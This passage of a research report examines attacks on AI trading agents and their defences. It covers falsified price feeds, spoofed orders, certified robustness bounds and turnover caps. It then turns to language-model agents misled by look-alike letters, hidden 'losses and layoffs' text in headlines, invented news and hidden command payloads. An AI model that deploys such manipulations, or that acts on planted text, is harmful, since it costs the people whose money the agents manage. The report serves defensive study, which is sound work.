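The last two rows compare planned changes with random ones, which Liang and colleagues did not do. Planned changes did better on both measures. The size of the gap is less certain, because for one fund all three published figures for the random version are identical to those of an unrelated method, which may be a copying error. Leaving out that fund hardly changes the difference in returns.

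The training method in the second row comes closest to a defence against a falsified data feed. It reduced the drawdown but earned slightly less than ordinary training. Xia and colleagues found better performance in a changing market, but they did not test any of the agents under attack, so it remains unknown whether the same training would protect an agent from someone who alters its data.

The strength of the training adversary also matters. The agent learns little if the adversary is too weak, but if it is too strong, the agent may learn that nothing it does helps and stop trading. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes adjusting the strength in every state so that the agent can still recover a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst and the normal result. Suppose an agent would normally earn 10% and the strongest attack would make it lose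 2%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary must leave the agent a way to earn at least 4%. The paper presents this as a general training method. Applying it to a portfolio agent would first require reliable estimates of both results, which are difficult to get from noisy returns.

### Smoother policies

A smoothness penalty discourages a policy from changing its decision when its input changes slightly. For a portfolio agent, training could maximise

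$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \big\|\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the vector of portfolio weights, $\delta$ a change to the input no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review several penalties of this kind. Researchers developed them for general reinforcement learning tasks, not for trading.

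Choosing $\epsilon$ is hard in a market. A typical stock moves by about 0.08% in a minute, and Nehemya and colleagues' attack changed prices by about 0.02%. A policy that ignores changes of 0.02% loses little, but one that ignores changes of 0.1% would also ignore most real one-minute movements.

Even a strict limit at each step allows large losses over time. Suppose the owner could guarantee that no permitted perturbation ever displaces more than 0.5% of the agent's wealth from one asset to another, compared with its choice on true data. If the true data would keep the portfolio unchanged, an adversary could displace 0.5% in one direction, then 0.5% in the other, and so on. Each reversal moves 1% of the portfolio, which is a turnover of 0.02 and costs 0.005% in commission. After 10,800 minutes, or 40 Taiwanese trading days, the agent has lost

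$$1-(1-0.00005)^{10{,}800} \approx 42\%.$$

The guarantee held at every single step.

An adversary can also gradually mislead an agent that starts each decision from its current portfolio. If the guarantee limits only how far an attack can move the agent from that portfolio, the adversary can push it 0.5% further in the same direction every minute. After 200 minutes, the agent could have moved all its money from one asset to another.

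### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. Li and colleagues describe a method called CROP, which certifies single decisions of a Q-network. It averages the network's action values over many noisy copies of the input. The decision then can't change unless the perturbation exceeds

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big],$$

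where $\sigma$ is the size of the added noise, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest average action values, scaled to lie between zero and one, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

If the best and second-best actions have values of 0.60 and 0.50, the decision is safe against perturbations up to $0.13\sigma$. If the values are 0.501 and 0.500, the limit is only about $0.001\sigma$. Trading agents often face close values like these, because the best asset for the next minute rarely has a much higher expected return than the runner-up. Such a certificate would therefore protect few of the agent's decisions.

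Other certificates cover the total reward of a whole run. They let the agent act on an input with random noise added, which partly hides any perturbation. If the total size of all the perturbations in the run is at most $\epsilon$, measured as a Euclidean distance, the altered and clean runs differ in probability by at most

$$D = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

If the agent always finishes with between 0.5 and 1.5 times its starting wealth, the attack can lower its average final wealth by at most $D$ times the starting wealth. This limit is 4% of starting wealth if $\epsilon$ is a tenth of the noise, 38% if the two are equal, and 95% if $\epsilon$ is four times the noise.

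Small price changes can exhaust this budget over a long horizon. An adversary who alters one price by 0.02% in each of 10,800 minutes uses a total of 0.02% × √10,800, or about 2.1%. With noise of 0.2%, that total is about ten times the noise, and the certificate guarantees almost nothing. Restoring the 4% limit would require noise of about 21%, which would hide nearly everything that happens in the market.

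Noise also costs a portfolio agent money if it acts on a newly randomised input every minute, because its portfolio weights fluctuate and it pays commission on each change. To limit this, the agent would have to average its decisions over many noisy copies of the input before trading, and the certificate would have to cover that averaged policy.

Li and colleagues extend these certificates to agents that dislike risk. Instead of the average total reward $X$, they certify

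$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[X], \qquad \beta<0,$$

so unpredictable results count against the policy. Their derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation, on the grounds that the effects carry through the rest of the run. They cite an earlier proof that supports a similar simplification when the added noise is Gaussian. An owner should still check it carefully before applying it to a market in which an adversary can alter every new price.

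They tested their method on two standard simulations, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, and on the problem of when to replace a machine. Training the agent to avoid risk generally raised the certified minimum, especially for large perturbations, but too much caution lowered it again. A portfolio agent would probably show the same pattern, because an agent that holds only cash is almost impossible to mislead but earns nothing.

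### Combining several defences

In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) left the policy unchanged and filtered its input. They passed each altered observation through three filters and averaged the results. One filter added small random noise. Another was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal observations. The third used principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns in the data.

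The defence was tested in a driving simulator, not on trading agents, with 100 runs per setting. The attacker used FGSM at every step.

| | Highway: average reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging traffic: average reward | Merging traffic: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Random noise only | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
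| Autoencoder only | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| Principal components only | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| All three, averaged | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combination of three filters recovered about half of the lost reward on the highway and 95% in merging traffic, far more than any filter alone. However, the attacker computed its perturbations for the policy without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could target them and the policy together, and the published tests don't show how much protection would remain. The noise filter also doesn't remove any of the perturbation, so about a third of it survives the averaging even if the other two filters remove all of it.

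In a market, filters that keep only normal patterns would treat real company news as an error, while an adversary who lowered all bank stocks together might go unnoticed. Mohan and colleagues' tables also give no results for the filters on clean data, so how much they reduce performance when nobody attacks is unknown.

Evidence from trading agents is less encouraging. The ensemble agent that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked in simulation still lost most of its returns. Only one of its three policies was in control at a time, and nothing corrected its inputs. This design differs from averaged filters, but the result shows that having several policies is not enough, since all of them used the same misleading order book.

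Several independent data sources would be more useful than several policies. If the program takes the middle of three prices, an adversary who controls one feed can't push the result outside the range of the other two. It is even simpler to leave out inputs that are easy to manipulate. The original EIIE leaves out order volumes, although this makes it perform somewhat worse on unmanipulated data.

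### Limits outside the network

A program between the agent and the broker can enforce limits that the policy can't override. It should calculate them from the broker's record of the account, because an adversary may have falsified the agent's own data. A limit on turnover restricts the needless trading that caused most of the loss in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The limit's time scale matters as much as its size. The table is based on a cost rate of 0.25%, 270 trading minutes a day, and an adversary who keeps the agent trading at the limit.

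| Cap on turnover | Largest cost per day | Wealth lost to costs in 40 days | Time to sell everything for cash | Time to switch the whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a minute | 1.3% | 42% | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1.0 a day | 0.25% | 10% | No delay | Until the next day |
| 1.0 a day and 5.0 in 40 days | 0.25% | 1.2% | No delay if enough allowance remains | Until the next day if enough allowance remains |

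The cap of 0.02 a minute is looser than it looks because it adds up to 5.4 a day. The daily cap is much safer and also lets the agent leave the market faster in an emergency, because it can use the whole allowance at once. Adding a limit for the full 40 days reduces the possible cost to about 1%.

A turnover cap can make the agent miss good trades. Suppose the agent holds only asset A and has good reason to move everything to asset B. Selling A and buying B takes a turnover of 2.0, so the daily cap lets it move only half today. If A does 4% worse than B before the agent can move the rest, the delay costs 2% of its wealth, as much as it would pay in commission over eight days of trading at the cap. An agent whose profits depend on frequent trading couldn't work under this cap.

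A cap also lets the adversary use up the day's allowance by causing one needless trade in the morning, leaving the agent unable to react in the afternoon. The owner could exempt sales for cash so that the agent can always reduce its risk. Each purchase could then be followed by an uncapped sale, so a cap of 1.0 on daily purchases would allow total turnover to average about 2.0 a day. Capping purchases at 0.5 would bring the total back to about 1.0.

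The owner should train the agent with the cap in place. An agent trained without a cap may attempt a large change, complete only part of it, and end up with a portfolio it would not have chosen.

Position limits and order throttles cover different risks. A position limit that allows at most 20% of wealth in any asset limits the loss to 6% of wealth if that asset falls by 30%. But it doesn't stop an adversary from moving 20% of the portfolio back and forth every minute, which would still lose the agent 99% of its wealth in 17 trading days. An order throttle, which limits the number of orders in a given time, can stop a program that sends thousands of orders by mistake. But an agent with 11 assets needs at most 11 orders a minute to trade its whole portfolio, so a slow attack could stay far below the limit.

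A stop rule halts trading after a certain loss. If an adversary forced a complete switch every minute, a rule that stops the agent at 10% below its peak would act within 22 minutes. The rule works poorly against a slow attack. The agent in the earlier example earns an average of 0.05% a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%. By a standard approximation, ordinary bad luck would trigger the rule after about 190 trading days on average. An attack that wiped out the agent's average gain would shorten this only to about 125 days. Raising the limit to 20% would reduce false stops to about one every 1,040 trading days, but would double the loss that the adversary can cause before trading stops.

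### Hiding part of the order book

None of these limits prevents an adversary from placing fake orders. Exchanges could make such orders less effective by changing what traders see. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, proposed hiding the best $K$ price levels on each side of the order book.

Suppose the bids are 100, 99, 98 and 97. In an ordinary market, a spoofer could place a large fake bid at 99, just behind the best one, where it looks convincing but is unlikely to fill at once. If the exchange hides the two best levels, traders can't see a bid at 99. The spoofer then has to place the fake bid at 97, just behind the highest visible bid of 98, where it is weaker evidence of what traders will really pay.

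The researchers simulated markets with 64 ordinary traders and one manipulator, who bought shares cheaply, placed fake bids for 200 units to raise the price, and then sold. The ordinary traders could choose strategies that used the order book to predict prices or ones that ignored it. The researchers hid one, two or four levels of the order book and looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching.

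In an ordinary market, the fake bids clearly raised the price. Hiding some levels of the order book greatly reduced this effect but also deprived honest traders of useful information. Strategies that read the book generally remained competitive with one or two levels hidden, but with four hidden, their use could fall sharply and ordinary traders gained less from trading. The benefits of hiding levels outweighed the drawbacks in a range of markets whose underlying values changed moderately. A manipulator could find the hidden levels by sending small orders, but the cost and risk of doing so exceeded the gains.

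The traders in this simulation followed fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning agents. Enhanced EIIE, for example, reads the volumes at the five best levels. If the exchange hid two levels, the agent would presumably read the next five instead, and an adversary could place fake orders there with even less risk that they fill. Hiding levels would help such an agent only if it had learned to give less weight to orders far from the current price.

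A fee for cancelled orders would make spoofing more expensive without hiding any of the order book, but honest market makers would also pay it, because they cancel orders constantly. The cloaking study cites figures showing that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq. It also cites research suggesting that a fee could discourage market makers and slow the recovery from a crash.

### What trading rules require

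The European Union already requires some of these controls. Its Delegated Regulation 2017/589, adopted in 2016, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to block orders with unreasonable prices, values or volumes, limit the number of messages they send, and monitor trading in real time. A strategy that has executed a set number of times must stop until a member of staff restarts it, and firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

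US Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a market, including those that give customers access. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The owner of a small trading agent might therefore be subject to these controls only through a broker.

The European regulation partly addresses manipulated inputs. It requires firms to protect the integrity and authenticity of their data and to run simulated cyberattacks on their systems each year, which should make it harder to tamper with a data feed inside the firm. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, adds broader requirements for the computer systems of financial firms in the EU. The American rule focuses on the orders a firm sends, not the data behind them.

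Neither the 2016 regulation nor the 2010 rule, as adopted, caps turnover or requires a firm to test how a trading policy responds to deliberately misleading market data. An agent under a slow attack could send orders of normal size at normal prices, each within its owner's capital limits, and pass every check on individual orders while losing the whole account to commissions.

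## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and which trading systems are exposed?

Traders have exploited the predictable reactions of trading programs in real markets. Two Norwegians did so with small but genuine trades, and an American with fake orders. Nobody has shown that the programs they exploited used reinforcement learning. A think tank has claimed that several Western institutions detected data poisoning in March 2025, but it gave no verifiable details. The evidence on agents built on language models comes from simulations, in which false news often misleads them.

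### Small trades against a pricing robot

Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran a market-making program for certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange to earn the difference between its buying and selling prices. The program changed both prices after every trade, however small. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two day traders who did not know each other made money from this flaw. They were Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

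Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's supreme court, divided their method into three phases:

1. Buy a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal selling price.
2. Buy a few more shares at a time. After each purchase, the robot withdraws the rest of its offer and raises both its prices.
3. Once the robot's buying price is high enough, sell all the shares back to it.

Suppose the robot starts by buying at 100 and selling at 101, and moves both prices by 0.5 after each trade.

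| Trade | Shares | Price per share | Robot's buying and selling prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a block | 1,000 | 101.0 | 100.5 and 101.5 |
| Make five small purchases | 10 each | 101.5 rising to 103.5 | 103.0 and 104.0 |
| Sell | 350 | 103.0 | 102.5 and 103.5 |
| Sell | 350 | 102.5 | 102.0 and 103.0 |
| Sell | 350 | 102.0 | 101.5 and 102.5 |

The trader pays 106,125 and receives 107,625, a gain of 1,500 before brokerage. This is the extreme case in the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues, in which every trade moves the price by the same amount regardless of size. If the robot had raised its prices only after someone bought everything on offer, the five small purchases would have had no effect.

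The real sequences usually took a few minutes. The men also ran them in reverse, selling first to push the price down and then buying the shares back. Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances, which earned him 243,000 kroner before brokerage, and the other with 30 instances, which earned him 156,442 kroner. On average, they made about 5,500 kroner per instance, though they occasionally lost money.

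Neither man needed a copy of the program. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that "after acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." After each purchase, the traders also received confirmation that they had traded with Timber Hill. This was a black-box attack on a live trading program, but it was unusually easy because the robot followed a simple rule and the shares traded so rarely that few other people interfered. An outsider would find it much harder to learn how a neural network responds to hundreds of inputs, especially on an exchange that doesn't name counterparties.

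The method involved planning over several steps, since the small purchases earned nothing by themselves and served only to make the later sales profitable. It also continued for months after the exchange's SMARTS surveillance system raised the first of several automatic alarms in December 2007. The exchange assigned an investigator in February and paused trading in one of the shares on 14 March because of the volatility. The last instance in the charges dates from 31 March.

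Oslo's district court convicted both men in 2010, giving them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscating 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the supreme court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two in May 2012. All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the legal definition of market manipulation, but the majority held, with some doubt, that punishing the men would go further than the law intended. The men had made real trades in the open, they were small players who had done little harm to the market, and expert witnesses said traders widely accepted such conduct.

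The minority pointed out that a human who kept losing money this way would soon stop, but the robot could repeat its mistake until the people responsible for it noticed. A reinforcement learning agent with a frozen policy could do the same. An agent that kept learning might correct the mistake, but it might also learn something else the adversary wanted.

### Fake orders aimed at other algorithms

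In the United States, Michael Coscia used fake orders to make other traders' programs react. According to the Seventh Circuit's 2017 ruling on his appeal, *USA v. Michael Coscia*, he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the order book was larger than the other. He commissioned two programs to exploit this in futures markets. Cartea and colleagues later measured a similar effect of order book imbalance on trading in Nasdaq data.

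In one sequence, Coscia's software offered to sell five copper contracts just above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, until someone bought the five contracts. Next it placed an order to buy five contracts one price step lower, along with large sell orders, which it cancelled once the five-contract order had filled. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million.

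The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work like a decoy, which he took to mean that they should "get a reaction from the other algorithms." According to witnesses from three trading firms, Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and XTX Markets probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars in total. A large firm wouldn't notice a $480 loss in its daily results, but thousands of such losses would be a substantial sum.

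A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017) describes his conviction as the first under the 2010 US anti-spoofing provision.

His orders were easy to distinguish from other people's once an investigator knew which account had sent them. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 36% of his small orders filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. The trial also produced these comparisons:

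| | Coscia | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that stood for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% |
| Average order size as a percentage of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% |

The programs he misled could not make these comparisons, because other traders' orders reach them without names.

The fill rate of 0.08% partly supports the assumption by Chen and colleagues that fake orders never execute, but at that rate 450,000 orders would still produce about 360 fills. Coscia also kept the rate low by cancelling within milliseconds, and orders that brief would rarely affect an agent like the one Chen and colleagues attacked. If an agent reads the book once a minute, an order that stands for two-thirds of a second has only about a 1% chance of being there when it does. An adversary would have to know exactly when the agent reads the book, or leave the orders standing for longer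 and accept more fills. The case is therefore better evidence of a threat to very fast trading programs than to portfolio agents that act every minute.

### The claim about March 2025

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a claim in 2026 that is much closer to the attacks in the research literature. It wrote that multiple Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading events in March 2025. It said the events suggested that "poisoning" attacks had subtly altered data inputs and market signals, distorted models' predictions and created small arbitrage opportunities, but that the details remain confidential.

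The account names no institution, market or attacker, and gives no figure for the losses. It also doesn't explain how the institutions ruled out other causes of unusual trades, such as a faulty data feed, a software error or a sudden change in the market. It is unclear whether "market signals" means a falsified feed or real orders. The institutions could have checked only the feed against a clean copy.

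The article's next paragraph states that a single "universal adversarial perturbation" can fool trading models in both white-box and black-box settings. This closely resembles the summary of the 2020 experiment in which Nehemya and colleagues added one fixed pattern to the inputs of price-forecasting networks. Their experiment supports the claim that such an attack is technically possible, but it is not evidence that anyone carried one out in 2025. It was also not poisoning in the usual sense, because it did not change the training data.

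In the Norwegian and American cases, by contrast, exchanges had records of individual orders, and courts heard witnesses who had examined them. The March 2025 claim is worth following up, but it can't yet count as evidence of such attacks on trading agents. It could if one of the institutions provided a single dated example showing the false data next to the true data.

### What reinforcement learning agents decide

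The number of trading systems at risk depends on how many firms use reinforcement learning and which decisions they leave to it. General reports on artificial intelligence (AI) in finance do not establish either. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, cites a Bloomberg report that asset managers and hedge funds increasingly build AI into their strategies, but AI here could mean anything from a program that summarises company reports to one that trades by itself.

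The same article describes a New York University study of almost a million institutional positions, which found that portfolios are becoming more alike, especially at firms that rely heavily on AI. If that similarity comes from shared models and data, attacks become more useful, because false information that misleads one firm's program may mislead many others, just as Nehemya and colleagues' perturbations fooled several networks.

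Some of the experiments hint at real use. One of the agents that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked came from a company, and one that Faghan and colleagues attacked ran in a framework that traders also use on live exchanges. These details don't show how much money such agents control.

Any estimate of exposure should separate order execution from portfolio choice. An execution agent is told, for example, to sell $10 million of shares by the end of the day, and decides only how to split and time the orders. If an attack worsens its average price by 0.1%, the firm loses $10,000. The agent stops when it has sold the shares and can't switch back and forth between assets. A portfolio agent managing $10 million can trade all of it again every minute, and each complete switch costs $50,000 at the commission in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

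An adversary could still take a little from every order an execution agent handles. A firm that sold $10 million a day for 250 trading days would lose $2.5 million if the adversary took 0.1% of each order. But this loss grows only with the amount the firm has decided to trade. So even if we knew that a bank used reinforcement learning for execution, we would know little about its exposure to an attack that works by causing needless trades.

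| System | How an outsider could influence it | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Execution agent | Orders that change the book or the price | The size of the order it has to complete |
| Market maker, such as Timber Hill's robot | Orders in the book, or trading with it directly | Limits on its inventory, and how often others trade with it |
| Portfolio agent | False prices, or fake orders if it reads the book | Limits on turnover and on each position |
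| Language-model agent | News and social media as well as prices | The size and frequency of its trades |

### Language models under manipulated prices

An agent built on a language model may lack the policy network that earlier attacks exploited, but it can still base a trade on false data. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models trading cryptocurrencies on four versions of historical prices. The first was clean, and the second contained random errors with a standard deviation of 2% and occasional jumps in trading volume. The third combined noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price briefly leaves its usual range. The fourth contained false signals designed to trigger popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

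Each score, out of 100, combines the model's return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and maximum drawdown. The table shows four of the 12 models.

| Model | Clean prices | Random noise | Mixed distortions | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

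Seven of the 12 models, including Grok, scored about 33 on every version, each varying by no more than 1.7 points. The paper's abstract instead reports eight of 13 models and a variation of less than one point. The extra model may be a second run of Qwen3-32B with extended thinking. That run also scored about 33, so longer reasoning made almost no difference to trading, although it raised the model's score for retrieving financial information by 26 points.

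Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models with constant scores hardly traded, or bought and held. Ignoring prices keeps an agent from being misled by them, but also from using them. Counting each model's trades would test this explanation. It can't account for every constant score, because Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and two other models traded actively and still scored 46 to 49 on every version.

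Gemma3-27B's score fell the most, by 28.5 points, but random noise caused that fall. The deliberately false signals lowered its score by only 7.5 points, and GPT-4o did better with them than on clean prices. The noise was also large, with errors of 2%, about 100 times the average change that Nehemya and colleagues made. Each model ran once, on six cryptocurrency tasks, so small differences could be due to chance.

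Yuan and colleagues also don't make clear whether the models' trades settled at the true or altered prices. If they settled at the altered prices, the test measured how well the models trade in an unusual market rather than how they respond to false information about a normal one.

### One altered headline

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested a more realistic attack in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. They altered the headlines about a single stock on a single day and measured the effect on 14 months of simulated trading, from February 2024 to April 2025. The trading system, which did not use reinforcement learning, managed $1 million in ten large American stocks. One neural network forecast each stock's next price, while FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, rated headlines from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

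For each stock, the system combined the forecast price change $\Delta_t$ with the average rating over seven days:

$$\Sigma_t = w_p\,\Delta_t + w_n\,\bar{s}_t, \qquad \bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=0}^{6} s_{t-k}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the average rating of day $t$'s headlines, and $w_p$ and $w_n$ are fixed weights. The system bet on a rise if $\Sigma_t$ exceeded a threshold and on a fall if it dropped below the negative of that threshold.

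The researchers tried two changes invisible to a human reader. One replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so the program no longer matched the headline to the company. The other added the words "losses and layoffs" as hidden text, which a browser doesn't display but is included in the model's input. On 1 August 2024, the hidden words changed the average rating of nine headlines about Nvidia from 0.50 to −0.89. Because of the seven-day average, this one-day change lowered the signal's news component by 0.20 on each of seven days. A false price has a similar lasting effect while it stays in a portfolio agent's input window.

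The researchers repeated the simulation for every stock and day with headlines. Without an attack, the system earned 19.2% over the 14 months.

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 99% no longer matched to the company | 66% changed between positive and negative |
| Average change in return, in percentage points | −3.67 | −3.18 |
| Worst case, in percentage points | −17.7 | −17.7 |

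An average loss of 3.67 percentage points is about $36,700, but the system would still have earned more than 15%, so Rizvani and colleagues argue that its owners would have little reason to suspect an attack. The attack can also increase returns. Look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines on 29 February 2024 raised the final return by 4.58 percentage points, while the same change to Tesla headlines one day earlier caused the worst loss.

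These losses are surprisingly large for such a small change. Without the language model, the system earned 7.9%, so 14 months of headlines about ten stocks added 11.3 points. Losing one stock's headlines for one day removed almost a third of that gain on average. An ordinary one-day gap in the news feed should cause the same loss, because the look-alike letters only make the program miss the news. The simulation may therefore be very sensitive to any early change in its positions, which affects how much money it has for later trades. If the undisturbed run was also lucky, almost any disturbance would lower the return on average. Interrupting the news feed on randomly chosen days, without an attack, would show how much of the loss depends on the attacker.

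Unlike the system in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the headline system must have lost most of its money by holding the wrong positions, not by paying commission. It paid half a cent per share, which is 0.0025% for a $200 stock and a hundredth of the rate in the earlier experiment. Even if it had switched its whole portfolio on each of about 290 trading days, commission would have taken only about 1.4%. A headline can therefore hurt even a system that trades slowly and pays little commission, if it leads to a bad position at the wrong time.

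Rizvani and colleagues report that the attacks also worked on systems using nine other language models. Both tricks should be easy to block, though, because a program can convert look-alike letters to standard ones and discard text that a browser would not show.

Neither this study nor *TraderBench* tests an attack planned over many steps. The headline attacker acts once, on a day chosen regardless of what the system holds, and the distortions in *TraderBench* do not respond to the models' trades. Rizvani and colleagues cite a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 that found six on attacks against algorithmic trading systems. They examined more than 25,000 further papers, up to September 2025, and found no others. They focused on leading conferences, so they missed some work, including the experiment by Ataiefard and Hemmati.

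### False facts and hidden commands

Removing hidden text does not protect an agent from a false story written in plain words. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks, invented news produced the trade the attacker wanted in 62% of attempts on average. Payloads aimed at the agent's controls, rather than its beliefs about the market, succeeded in 14%. The invented stories worked because they contained marks of credibility that real news also has, so a filter that looks only at the text can't distinguish them from real news. The paper recommends checking where a story came from and limiting the size of trades based on it.

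*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) studies trading systems in which several language models share the work, such as an analyst that reads social media and a coordinator that makes the decision. The attacker can only add social media posts, using another language model to write plausible ones within a fixed budget. The study measures how far the false information in the posts spreads from the analyst to the coordinator and into the trading results. Some ways of connecting the models and instructing the coordinator weakened the effect, so a system's exposure depends on its design as well as the choice of model.

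*Track or Follow?* (2026) similarly found that planted facts and press releases changed the signals of a news-based trading system, but hidden instructions did not. The signals were of little use even without an attack. Their rank correlation with later returns was −0.024, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The correlation is weak partly because news on the web often appears after the price has moved. Changing such signals would therefore cost the system little on average beyond commission.
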